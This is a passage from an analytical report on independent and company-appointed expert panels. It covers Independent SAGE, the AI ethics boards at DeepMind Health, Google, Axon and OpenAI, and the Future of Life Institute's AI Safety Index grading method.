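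Ian Boyd, a member of the official group, told Clarke that the name "almost certainly created confusion" and was a device for causing unnecessary friction. Vallance has said he warned the panel about this. The word "independent" also offended some official advisers, most of whom were unpaid university scientists. Gavin Morgan, a psychologist on the behavioural subgroup, felt that the panel was almost challenging "our professionalism and our own independence". James Wilsdon, a professor of research policy who studied the panel, admired its communication but thought the borrowed name made it seem more authoritative than it was.

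### Whether the rivalry made SAGE more open

The government released the names of most SAGE members on 4 May, the day of the rival panel's first meeting. A GoFundMe appeal, *Support IndieSage*, claimed that the panel had "prompted" Vallance to do this, but Pillay told Clarke that he would not claim to have influenced the date. Newspapers had been demanding the names since April, and Vallance had reportedly long favoured publication. King's launch may have hurried a decision that officials were already close to making. Allyson Pollock, a professor of public health, was not a neutral judge because she had helped found the panel, but she had left on bad terms and had little reason to flatter it. She still credited it with achieving a lot on the publication of SAGE's membership, minutes and papers.

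The panel had less effect on decisions about the virus itself. From June 2020 it supported "zero Covid", a policy of suppressing the virus and eventually eliminating it, as New Zealand was trying to do. The British government never publicly considered this. Scotland was more receptive, but Christina Pagel, a mathematician on the panel, said that the politicians who took up its recommendations tended to be "the ones without that much power". Wilsdon suggested a less direct effect, that a stronger case for lockdowns moved the middle of the debate towards them. This is plausible but very hard to test.

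Official advice did not guarantee action either. In September 2020 SAGE recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, but ministers waited until November to impose one. Independent SAGE called for a circuit breaker only after SAGE had. Pagel said in October 2020 that it was "very rare" for the two groups' advice to diverge, so on many questions Independent SAGE was adding public pressure to advice ministers already had. Michie, who worked in both, later argued that Britain had plenty of high-quality scientific advice and did badly partly because of the relationship between scientists and policymakers.

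Hallett's Inquiry concluded that SAGE gave high-quality advice under intense pressure and needed no fundamental change, though it found weaknesses in how SAGE recruited experts and how government commissioned its advice. In a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Government Office for Science, which runs SAGE, argued that nobody had offered a convincing alternative and that many critics had misunderstood SAGE's role. Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) reports that the Inquiry recommended choosing SAGE's experts through open recruitment. That would partly address King's complaint about a closed circle, without giving a rival panel any official role.

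### Scientists as campaigners

Pollock's departure shows how the wish to influence policy affected the panel's own work. In the summer of 2020 she declined to endorse its reports on face masks and mass testing, because she thought the evidence on benefits and harms was still too uncertain. She asked the panel to print a note of dissent with her reasons. Other members objected, and in September the panel did not renew her membership.

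Pillay explained the objection in an email that Clarke saw. He called the panel "an ad hoc group of generally similar-minded experts" who wanted a rapid effect on policy, and wrote that minority reports would significantly reduce that effect. Four months earlier Anthony Costello, another member, had promised to bring together different viewpoints. The official group also issued consensus statements, so it was no better at showing the public where its members disagreed. But King had founded his panel to open up the debate, and its unanimity was weaker evidence once a member who disagreed had lost her seat. The government had no part in this, so even a panel that is independent of the people it advises can put pressure on its own members to agree.

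David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, thought the panel had gone beyond what scientists can know. He told Clarke that experts can estimate the harms and benefits of a policy, but unless the answer is obvious they cannot say what people should do, because that means weighing values that no single discipline covers. Pillay said he had held much the same view until the pandemic. "The whole covid response has been very political," he said, "and science has had to become political." The panel told the *BMJ* in a statement that its members knew they had to address uncertainty, but also that others had exploited the claim that an issue is too complex for policy to address. It cited research on how the food, drink, alcohol and gambling industries had used such arguments to undermine public health policies. Watterson (2021) defended the members in *Independent SAGE can be judged on its successes*,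 calling them "independent analysts" whose reports were valuable summaries of research.

Both sides have a point, but the panel could have met most of Spiegelhalter's objection by separating its findings from its recommendations. A reader could then have accepted its infection figures for schools but weighed the harm of losing two weeks of school differently. The panel usually presented the two together. In July 2021 members signed a letter that opposed lifting England's last restrictions and highlighted the health secretary's warning that cases could reach 100,000 a day. Cases peaked that summer at around 45,000 a day. The panel stood by the letter, saying that people had been more cautious than the rules required. That may be true, but then the panel had judged the policy without allowing enough for how people would behave, even though it had its own group of behavioural scientists.

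The *BMJ* was a partner in some of the panel's events, and its editor chaired one session, so it was not a neutral observer. *COVID-19 advocacy bias in the BMJ* (2024), a study that had not been peer reviewed, compared how often the journal published work by leaders of Independent SAGE and an allied campaign with how often it published work by official advisers and other scientists. It concluded that the journal had heavily promoted the campaigners' views, mainly in short opinion and analysis pieces. Counting articles cannot show that the views were wrong, and campaigners naturally write more opinion pieces. The *BMJ* also published Clarke's feature, which contains most of the criticisms described here.

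### Abuse of the scientists

Stuart Wainwright, who ran the Government Office for Science, told the Inquiry that publishing SAGE's advice and minutes led to more abuse of its scientists, some of whom needed counselling and security advice, according to openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*. Vallance's stated reason for secrecy was therefore real. Whitty, who was accosted in a London park, warned in BBC News' *Covid Inquiry* that threats to experts could weaken the response to future disasters.

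The Inquiry also put some of the blame on ministers. It found that talk of "following the science" gave the false impression that decisions rested solely on SAGE's advice, and may have contributed to the hostility (reprinted in East Devon Watch, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). The government could have published the evidence while making clear that ministers were responsible for the decisions. It could also have prepared its advisers better. The Guardian (2021) reported that many advisers praised the support they received, but some would have liked a warning and security advice before they signed up.

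In July 2021 The Citizens posted a list of the members of the government's vaccine committee on Twitter and invited followers to ask the members whether they all believed that long Covid was "in the mind". An anonymous senior scientist called this an invitation to harassment. The Citizens replied that a small group of Independent SAGE's critics had deliberately misinterpreted the post. Independent SAGE's scientists had not written it, but they had chosen to rely on The Citizens for publicity while asking the public to trust the panel as a calmer and more open source of advice.

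## Panels appointed by the companies they advise: DeepMind Health, Google, Axon and OpenAI

Independent SAGE could say what it liked about the government, but it had no right to see official papers. A company that sets up its own panel can give the experts documents, interviews with staff and a budget, but it usually chooses the members and can end the arrangement when it wants. DeepMind Health, Google, the police supplier Axon and OpenAI each set up such a panel between 2016 and 2026, but none of the panels had the power to block a product.

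### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers, 2016 to 2018

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, in July 2015. Its first medical product was Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses when blood tests suggest acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function with few early symptoms. Streams applied a standard formula from the National Health Service and used no AI. Critics worried mainly that a company owned by Google was handling patients' records.

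When DeepMind founded its health unit in February 2016, it also announced a panel of outside reviewers. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the nine-member panel. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, Huppert describes unusually generous terms. The reviewers could look at anything except confidential patient data, signed no confidentiality agreement, and could tell the press whatever they learned. They had to publish a report every year, and the company had no control over its contents.

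The members of DeepMind Health's panel worked unpaid to signal their independence. DeepMind gave them £50,000 to commission their own experts, but they spent £59,315 in the first year, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*. Hetan Shah, who then ran the Royal Statistical Society, praised the arrangement in comments collected by the Science Media Centre and urged other companies that handle sensitive data to do the same.

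Part of the money went to a security firm, which examined everything from the app's code to the locks on the data centre. The panel published the firm's full report, including a few minor failings. Huppert asked Microsoft's health division whether it would allow the same, and says he was told it had no need to because it knew its software was secure.

The panel also commissioned a legal opinion on whether DeepMind had misused the Royal Free's records. DeepMind paid for it, though Huppert thinks the company did not know which lawyer the panel had hired until afterwards. The opinion cleared DeepMind. The Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, was investigating the same agreement and announced her findings in July 2017, one day before the panel published. She ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act when it supplied patient details for testing the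 app. The second report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) notes that she agreed with the panel's lawyer on the central point, that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf and the hospital remained in control of it. Huppert goes further and says she also concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. Either way, a regulator with legal powers had reached much the same view as the lawyer, which is about the best check an outsider could hope for when a company pays for an opinion that clears it.

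DeepMind had no duty to respond to the panel, but it published a reply to each report. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017) admits that the first year had "not been an easy ride", while King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, thanks the reviewers for challenges that "make us better". Companies can write such things cheaply. The changes in the company's behaviour between the two reports are better evidence:

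- In 2017 the reviewers criticised its weak engagement with the public. A year later they called this the area of "most radical transformation", and an outside specialist whom they had commissioned agreed.
- They had asked for openly published contracts with the public sector. DeepMind put its next two hospital agreements on its website.
- They had warned that staff might start to ignore the app's alerts if it sent too many. A year later DeepMind was looking at ways to let users subscribe only to the alerts that concerned their role.

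DeepMind Health made much less progress in explaining its relationship with Google. The reviewers had complained about this in 2017, and in 2018 they found the explanation still conspicuously absent. Their second report also questioned the unit's business model and its potential to become a monopoly (Lovett, *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*). DeepMind Health could fix an alert or publish a contract by itself, but it probably could not decide its parent company's plans.

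The reviewers became slightly less independent of DeepMind in 2018. They thought they could not keep working unpaid as their task grew more complex, and agreed with DeepMind on a fee of £6,157 a year each, with more for the chair. The chair and a company representative would jointly nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. The reviewers also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything apart from the annual report, so that it could reply. DeepMind gained no right to remove anything, so this condition was mild compared with American officials' seven-month hold on the physicists' report on beam weapons.

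The second annual report set out twelve principles, including reasonable profit, openness with the public and fair competition, and DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against them every year. The panel ended after about two and a half years, without producing a third report, because DeepMind Health ended. The research returned to the main part of DeepMind, and the applied work, including Streams, went to Google Health. Neither set up an equivalent panel.

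Huppert calls the experiment "a mixed bag". He thinks the panel improved the company but did not persuade the public to trust it, partly because journalists were used to sanitised reports and took each criticism as a hint of something worse. He also sees a drawback in the reviewers' freedom from confidentiality agreements. They had a right to information about DeepMind Health and could speak freely about its hospital app, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, required such agreements, so nobody could tell them what was happening there. As a result, they knew little about the corporate decisions that would determine whether their panel survived. Embedded evaluators at AI companies face the same trade-off between access to information and freedom to discuss it.

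### Google's council and the choice of members

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to discuss difficult questions about its AI principles, such as how to handle facial recognition. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google did not have to follow its advice.

One of the eight members was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her public statements about transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council, saying that it was not the right forum for him. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

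The council therefore produced no advice that anyone could assess. Schuett and colleagues attribute the collapse to "disputable members", but people disagreed about what was wrong with the choice of members. Google could argue that a company with customers of every political persuasion needs conservative advisers, and American law, for a similar reason, requires official committees to be fairly balanced. The petitioners replied, in effect, that a seat on an ethics council is an honour as well as an advisory role, and that Google had given it to someone who opposed the rights of people its technology could harm. A more expert council would not have settled this argument, because the petitioners weren't complaining about a lack of expertise.

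Google had made the problem harder by choosing the members itself and announcing a finished list. Employees who disliked one name had no earlier chance to object, and Google had no published procedure to cite in defence of its choice. If it had first said which interests and kinds of knowledge the council should represent, and had let outside bodies nominate candidates, critics could still have opposed James, but they would have had to explain why the procedure was unfair. DeepMind's reviewers also worried about their own selection, which they described as ad hoc, and Huppert later asked why the public should have accepted them as its representatives.

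The employees were also unusually powerful critics because Google needed their work and many of them were hard to replace, so a petition from them mattered more than an angry newspaper column. Within days, they made the company abandon a decision it had announced, which the council could not have done. A council that staff regarded as illegitimate would also have struggled to do its job, since advisers inside a company depend on employees for honest answers.

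### Axon's vote on armed drones

Axon, called Taser until 2017, sells electric stun weapons and body cameras to police forces. By 2022, when it announced plans for flying stun weapons, it had consulted an outside AI ethics board for about four years. The board's members were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Schuett and colleagues say there were eleven, but the board's last vote was 8 to 4, and other accounts also say twelve.

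For most of that time the board was fairly influential. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition off its products, withdraw software for collecting data from social media, and support laws to control number-plate readers. The members were describing their own achievements, but The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) confirms that the company banned facial recognition on its body cameras after the board's work.

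The board spent more than a year on a proposal for a limited trial in which police would use an armed drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. In the spring of 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against the trial. It knew Axon could go ahead anyway, so it also specified the controls a responsible trial would need, and members began writing a public report.

On 24 May a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to develop stun drones for schools and other public places, with cameras watching the surroundings all the time. The board had never considered such a use, and for years it had warned Axon against constant surveillance. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he "begged" Smith not to go public before consulting the board, as its operating principles required. In its announcement,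 reprinted by UAS Vision, Axon acknowledged the earlier disagreement, mentioning that the board had reviewed police drones before the shooting and had taken a majority vote.

Nine members resigned. Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one who left had been willing to see the police test an armed drone. This suggests they were protesting about more than the weapon. They wrote that they had accepted their role as "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that the company had now ignored its promise to consult them.

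Axon paused the project almost at once, though news reports differ slightly on the sequence. Some say the pause followed the resignations on Monday 6 June. Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022), a Reuters story, dates Smith's statement to the Sunday, after one member had told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were leaving. According to PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022), Smith attributed the pause to the wider public discussion and said he had meant to "initiate a conversation". In a statement printed by Police Magazine, he called a stun drone in schools "an idea, not a product". The resignations very likely hastened the pause, though a plan to put armed drones in schools would have attracted fierce criticism without them.

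Axon remained interested in stun drones. In April 2023 it wrote about adding "less-lethal" weapons to robots in the longer term, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for military and police use. It had not shipped any stun drones to customers by the time of its 2022–2023 annual report, but in September 2023 it told The Markup that it was still exploring the concept, mainly for police use.

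### Resignation as a panel's only sanction

Members of a panel with no binding power can still hurt a company by resigning publicly. The company has usually set up the panel partly to reassure customers, staff and legislators, who will see a mass resignation as a sign that the outsiders who looked most closely have lost confidence. This sign is credible because the members give up their access and any chance of influencing later decisions, while a critic with no ties to the company has neither to lose.

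The threat of resignation can restrain a company before anybody resigns, but only up to a point. If a hypothetical product is worth $10 million to the company and a mass resignation would cost it $15 million in lost business, a believable threat is enough to stop the product. If the product is worth $50 million, the company will accept the resignations and go ahead. The panel then can't influence any later products, including less valuable ones it could have stopped by threatening to resign.

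Members therefore have good reason to accept many smaller defeats and save their resignations for something serious, as Axon's members did. But outsiders may assume that members who stay approve of what the company is doing, and the company can benefit from the reputation of experts who privately think it is wrong. Members also don't always get the chance to threaten resignation in time. Smith announced his plan nine days after the shooting, and after that, backing down would embarrass him whether or not anybody resigned.

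In September 2022 Axon created a new panel, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice-presidents leads it, and a year later Axon's website carried neither the council's reports nor its operating principles. A new panel can also resign, but the company chooses its members after seeing the previous ones resign, and is unlikely to look for people who would do the same.

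The former members still had their expertise, and in January 2023 they published a report that called for safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers, and a human decision before any drone used force. But they had lost what their farewell statement called an "unparalleled view" of police suppliers' plans, so they could now comment only on plans that Axon chose to reveal.

A single resignation has less effect than a joint one. The company can replace one member, and if the most critical people leave one by one, those who remain will agree with management more often. When nine members of Axon's panel resigned together, the company could not present the problem as one person's disagreement.

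A right to publish is more useful in ordinary times because a panel can use it repeatedly. DeepMind's reviewers criticised the company in 2017, kept their access, and returned to the same subjects in 2018. Axon's board also published reports, but on the company's website, and The Markup found in 2023 that they seemed to have disappeared. Their old address led to Smith's letter about the pause. A panel that wants its work to stay public should keep copies somewhere the company does not control.

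### OpenAI's well-being council and the erotic mode

OpenAI introduced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The family of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself that April was already suing the company over his conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT. The council's eight members specialised in subjects such as psychology, psychiatry, child development and how people use computers. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists them.

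OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that members will advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, and that OpenAI remains "responsible for the decisions we make". It promises regular meetings with the company's teams. It does not mention pay, a right to see documents, a right to publish or any duty on OpenAI to respond to the advice. OpenAI chose the members. Some had already advised it informally, and it says their comments shaped the wording of the alerts parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress.

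Within hours of OpenAI introducing the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, Altman had not warned employees, and the timing annoyed some of them. Poor coordination therefore seems a likelier explanation than an attempt to use the experts to make the erotica look respectable.

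The council's reaction became public only through a leak. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said OpenAI told the council in January that it was going ahead with erotic chats despite the members' earlier reservations, and that the members were "unanimous—and furious". The members reportedly warned that the chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to take part. One member spoke of a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder writes that the council voted, but the Journal's account describes only unanimous opposition.

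OpenAI's public statements and the leaks give overlapping accounts of the feature. The first two rows below come from the Hindustan Times reprint. The third comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

| Subject | OpenAI's statements | Press reports, largely from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
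| Keeping children out | Its system for guessing users' ages performs about as well as others in the industry and will never be foolproof | At one point the system took about 12 per cent of minors for adults |
| Delay in early March 2026 | Other products had priority | Internal concerns and technical problems also played a part |
| Shelving in late March 2026 | It will study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding | Some investors saw too little profit for the risk, and engineers struggled to keep illegal scenarios out |

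ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the error rate were the same across all of them, the system would treat about 12 million children as adults.

If the leak is accurate, the council's opposition deserves some weight, because OpenAI chose the members and had no obvious reason to pick critics of its plans. Team B's sponsors, by contrast, chose members known to share their view of the Soviet Union. But most of the council's members study mental health or children's development, and none was appointed to represent adults who wanted the feature. Altman argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", and some employees compared the ban on erotica with older bans on discussing gay and transgender people. A council that included a civil liberties lawyer might have opposed the feature less unanimously, or asked for stricter age checks instead.

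The council probably did not change the decision. OpenAI heard its objections in January and continued with the feature. It shelved the feature in March, after technical failures, complaints from staff and doubts among investors. The investors' objection may have been decisive, according to The Next Web. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) names employees and investors, but not the council, as the source of the concern. OpenAI's plan to study emotional attachment resembles the council's warning, but the company could have taken the idea from its own staff, who had listed emotional over-reliance as a risk in internal documents.

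The leak may have helped more than the meeting did, because investors and the public learned of the experts' warning a few weeks before the company backed down. No source shows that it changed anyone's mind. The council's members had no agreed way to publish their views, so readers learned them from anonymous people whose choice of quotations nobody could check.

OpenAI has not ruled out releasing the feature. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that it was "on hold", according to Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six council members instead of eight, without explaining why Sara Johansen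 of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford were missing. If either left in protest, the departure had no effect as a sanction, because the public did not hear of it.

### Options for designing an ethics board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. They wrote before OpenAI set up its council, but their options fit all four cases reasonably well.

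Overseeing releases is the responsibility that bears most directly on safety. They call the decision to deploy a system a decisive moment because the company can still find dangerous flaws and stop. A board could require a staged release, in which the company publishes a weaker version first and a stronger one only if nobody seriously misuses it. With enough power, it could delay or veto a release. But at Axon and OpenAI, the trouble started much earlier, when a chief executive promised a product in public. A board that becomes involved just before release has to ask the company to break a promise as well as change a plan. Axon's operating principles addressed this by requiring consultation beforehand, but Smith could ignore them with no consequence except the members' resignations.

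A board could also interpret the company's ethical principles, which is roughly what Google wanted its council to do. Schuett and colleagues warn that this achieves little if the principles are mainly a public relations tool, and they think it works better when the principles are public and the board's interpretation is binding. Google's principles were public, but its council's interpretations would not have been binding, and the council collapsed before making any.

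They also worry that employees may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to do it for them, but there is no sign of this at OpenAI, where staff wrote down many of the same dangers that worried the council. They also see a board as a contact point for whistleblowers, but the people who described the January meeting went to a newspaper. OpenAI's published terms didn't give the council that role, and complaining to the council may not have seemed useful when it had just failed to persuade management.

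The most obvious remedy for a board that its company ignores is to make its decisions binding. Meta already has an Oversight Board whose rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts it must follow. A binding vote at Axon would have stopped the police trial, but it might not have stopped Smith from talking about schools, since he was announcing an idea and had nothing to release yet. Binding power would also make the choice of members far more contentious. Google's employees protested the appointment of someone who could only have given advice, and they would have had more reason to object if she could have decided what the company sold.

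The DeepMind reviewers' budget mattered more than its size suggests. Schuett and colleagues point out that reviewing risk management takes a great deal of time, and expertise that most board members lack. DeepMind's reviewers had the same problem, and for less than £60,000 in a year they hired lawyers, security testers and other specialists to help. Testing a frontier AI model would cost much more than auditing a phone app, and the testers would have to look for abilities that the developer may not know the model has. The panel should still choose its own specialists and publish what they find.

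The four companies explored legal structure less than any other option. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the board could be a separate organisation, perhaps a non-profit, with a contract governing its relationship with the company. With such a contract, Axon's members could have pointed to a breach, and OpenAI's could have had a written right to publish their objections after a fixed delay. A contract could also guarantee funding for several years, even if the company came to dislike the panel. DeepMind's reviewers signed only a pledge. A contract with DeepMind Health alone would have helped them little, because the unit ceased to exist. They would have needed one with Alphabet, whose affairs they had never been free to examine.

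## The panel that grades AI companies for the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. A panel of outside experts grades each company from A to F. The companies did not ask for these grades, whereas OpenAI and Axon picked the experts who advised them. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fourth and latest edition, covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

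Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody". The forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes the remark from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In its short summary of the 2026 edition, the institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", which may feel like shaming to a company that gets an F.

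### From evidence to grade

The institute's staff do most of the work before the reviewers see anything.

1. Staff choose the companies, mainly those with the most capable models, and include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.
2. They choose 37 indicators, which they sort into six domains.
3. They collect company documents, research papers, test results and news reports, and email each company a survey of 35 questions.
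4. Seven reviewers receive the evidence. Each gives the companies a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise. A written scale describes each letter, but reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.
5. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score.

The risk assessment domain covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. The current harms domain includes results on standard safety tests and the record of real incidents. The safety frameworks domain covers the companies' published rules for what they will do if a model proves dangerous. The existential safety domain covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The other two domains are governance and accountability, and information sharing.

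Some of the material comes from other non-profits. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, supplied the indicators for safety frameworks and the evidence behind its own ratings. The count of safety research papers extends a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies. By that count, Anthropic had published 46 papers, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. The other four companies had published none.

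The institute relies on investigative journalists for some of what the companies have not published. It asks the companies for more in its survey, which they may ignore. The institute can't verify the answers and says it must assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't judge how well a company protects its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. Evaluators who work inside a company can look into such things themselves.

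### The grades and the disagreement behind them

An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The earlier scores in this table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest grade | Answered 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
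| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F | No |

Each letter grade has a minimum score, which is 2.3 for a C+. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade to a C, although one passage in the 2026 report still lists it as a C+. A change of 0.03 is too small to mean anything, especially as the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators since the winter. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 and then more than halved. The company's conduct probably did not change that much, so some of the swing must come from changes in the available evidence or in how the reviewers interpreted it.

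The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of how far the reviewers differed, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or disagreed widely about the same evidence. If three reviewers all give a company a D+, the published grade is D+. If they choose B, D and F, the average is (3 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1.33, which is also a D+.

The reviewers' written remarks show a little of their disagreement. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported these companies for punishing whistleblowers. Confidentiality may let reviewers grade more frankly, but the institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers.

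### How Meta got a D+ for governance

Meta's grade for governance and accountability rose from D in the winter edition, according to the Future of Life Institute, to D+ in summer 2026. The reviewers had evidence on four indicators:

- **Legal structure.** The entry for Meta says only that it is a for-profit company. Anthropic and OpenAI have long entries about legal arrangements meant to protect their missions from commercial pressure.
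- **Openness about whistleblowing.** Meta's code of conduct mentions a whistleblower policy that the public cannot obtain. In its survey answers, Meta said it was developing a procedure for staff to report breaches of its safety framework, anonymously if they wished.
- **Quality of the whistleblowing policy.** Meta scored 4.7 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google and 5.4 for OpenAI.
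- **Treatment of people who speak out.** Meta obtained an emergency ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir, at a cost of $50,000 for each breach. It argued that she had broken a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company.

The institute's staff, not the reviewers, calculated the score of 4.7. They marked each policy on 29 points in five categories. Meta's score is the mean of its category averages, which were 6.9 for ways of reporting, 5.7 for protection from retaliation, 1.6 for investigations, 2.0 for oversight of the system and 7.5 for rules specific to AI. Staff gave no marks where they had no information, so the low figure for investigations may partly reflect what Meta left out. The high figure for AI rules seems to include credit for the procedure Meta was still developing.

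On the reviewers' scale, a C means basic accountability with "limited clarity or inconsistent application", and a D means weak governance with vague roles. Meta's written policies alone might have earned a C, but the reviewers marked the company down for "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" and for other cases of suppressing dissent. That seems fair, because a reporting policy is little use to employees who fear what happens to critics. But under the same method, a reviewer who thought a dispute over a memoir revealed little about AI safety could have given a higher grade.

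The same domain shows how much the index rewards published policies. Alibaba dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, and the reviewers counted the dismissal against the company. It still received a D-, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had no reported cases of retaliation, received Fs. The difference is probably due to Alibaba's published code, which forbids retaliation.

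### What the convener's views change

The reviewers are independent of the companies in the usual ways. The companies do not choose them, pay them or see their individual grades. The reviewers volunteered, and the institute says it picked them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

The institute advocates for AI regulation. In December 2026 it published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposed American law that would require independent testing of AI systems before anyone uses them and ban the most dangerous ones. Five months earlier, the index report had concluded that the industry could no longer be left to govern itself and needed external verification. The report attributes this view to the panel, but the institute publishes the report and decides which of the reviewers' remarks to quote.

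Several reviewers had also taken public positions on AI before they graded the companies. Stuart Russell co-convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. On the index's web page, the Future of Life Institute quotes Krueger calling the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Its biographies don't describe any of the seven reviewers as sceptical about catastrophic risk.

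Two of the indicators reflect the institute's own interests. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether its leaders endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public supports it. A company could oppose that ban and still test its models carefully. But the reviewers don't seem to have given the endorsement much weight. The head of Z.ai signed, and his company got a D for information sharing. No leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed, and those companies got a B+ and two B-s.

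The existential safety domain matters more because it makes up a sixth of the overall score. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover companies' strategies for existential risk. Nobody got more than a D+ here, although the report's text mentions a C-. The effect of the domain on Anthropic's grade is easy to estimate:

1. Anthropic's six domain scores add up to 6 × 2.66 = 15.96.
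2. Its D+ for existential safety stands for a score of at least 1.3 and less than 1.7.
3. Without that domain, the other five add up to between 14.26 and 14.66, an average of about 2.85 to 2.93. That would be a B-.

So the headline finding, that no company scored above a C+, depends on a domain that reflects the convener's main concern. The same calculation leaves the top four companies in the same order. The ranking is more informative than the grades, because low grades were predictable from this convener, but it had no obvious reason to prefer one company to another. The domain is also fair to include, since several of these companies say they are trying to build systems that match or exceed human abilities, and it is reasonable to ask how they would control those systems.

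### Criticism of the method

One reviewer criticized the current harms domain as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Standard tests miss harms such as self-harm after conversations with a chatbot, or the effects of AI on education. The institute agreed, advised readers to treat test results as a minimum, and promised to widen the domain, which it had begun to do in this edition by adding two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

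Newspapers can make the grades sound more exact than they are. The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline for the index's winter edition, *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), suggests that the index tests companies against an agreed standard, which it does not. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more careful, warning that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

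Companies in different countries are also hard to compare. American companies tend to publish voluntary promises, while Chinese companies follow binding rules and official standards and publish less about themselves. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law and lets them decide how much weight to give it. It then says that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". But a binding rule may protect the public better than a promise a company can withdraw, and the 2026 report describes American companies doing this.

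### Whether the companies changed anything

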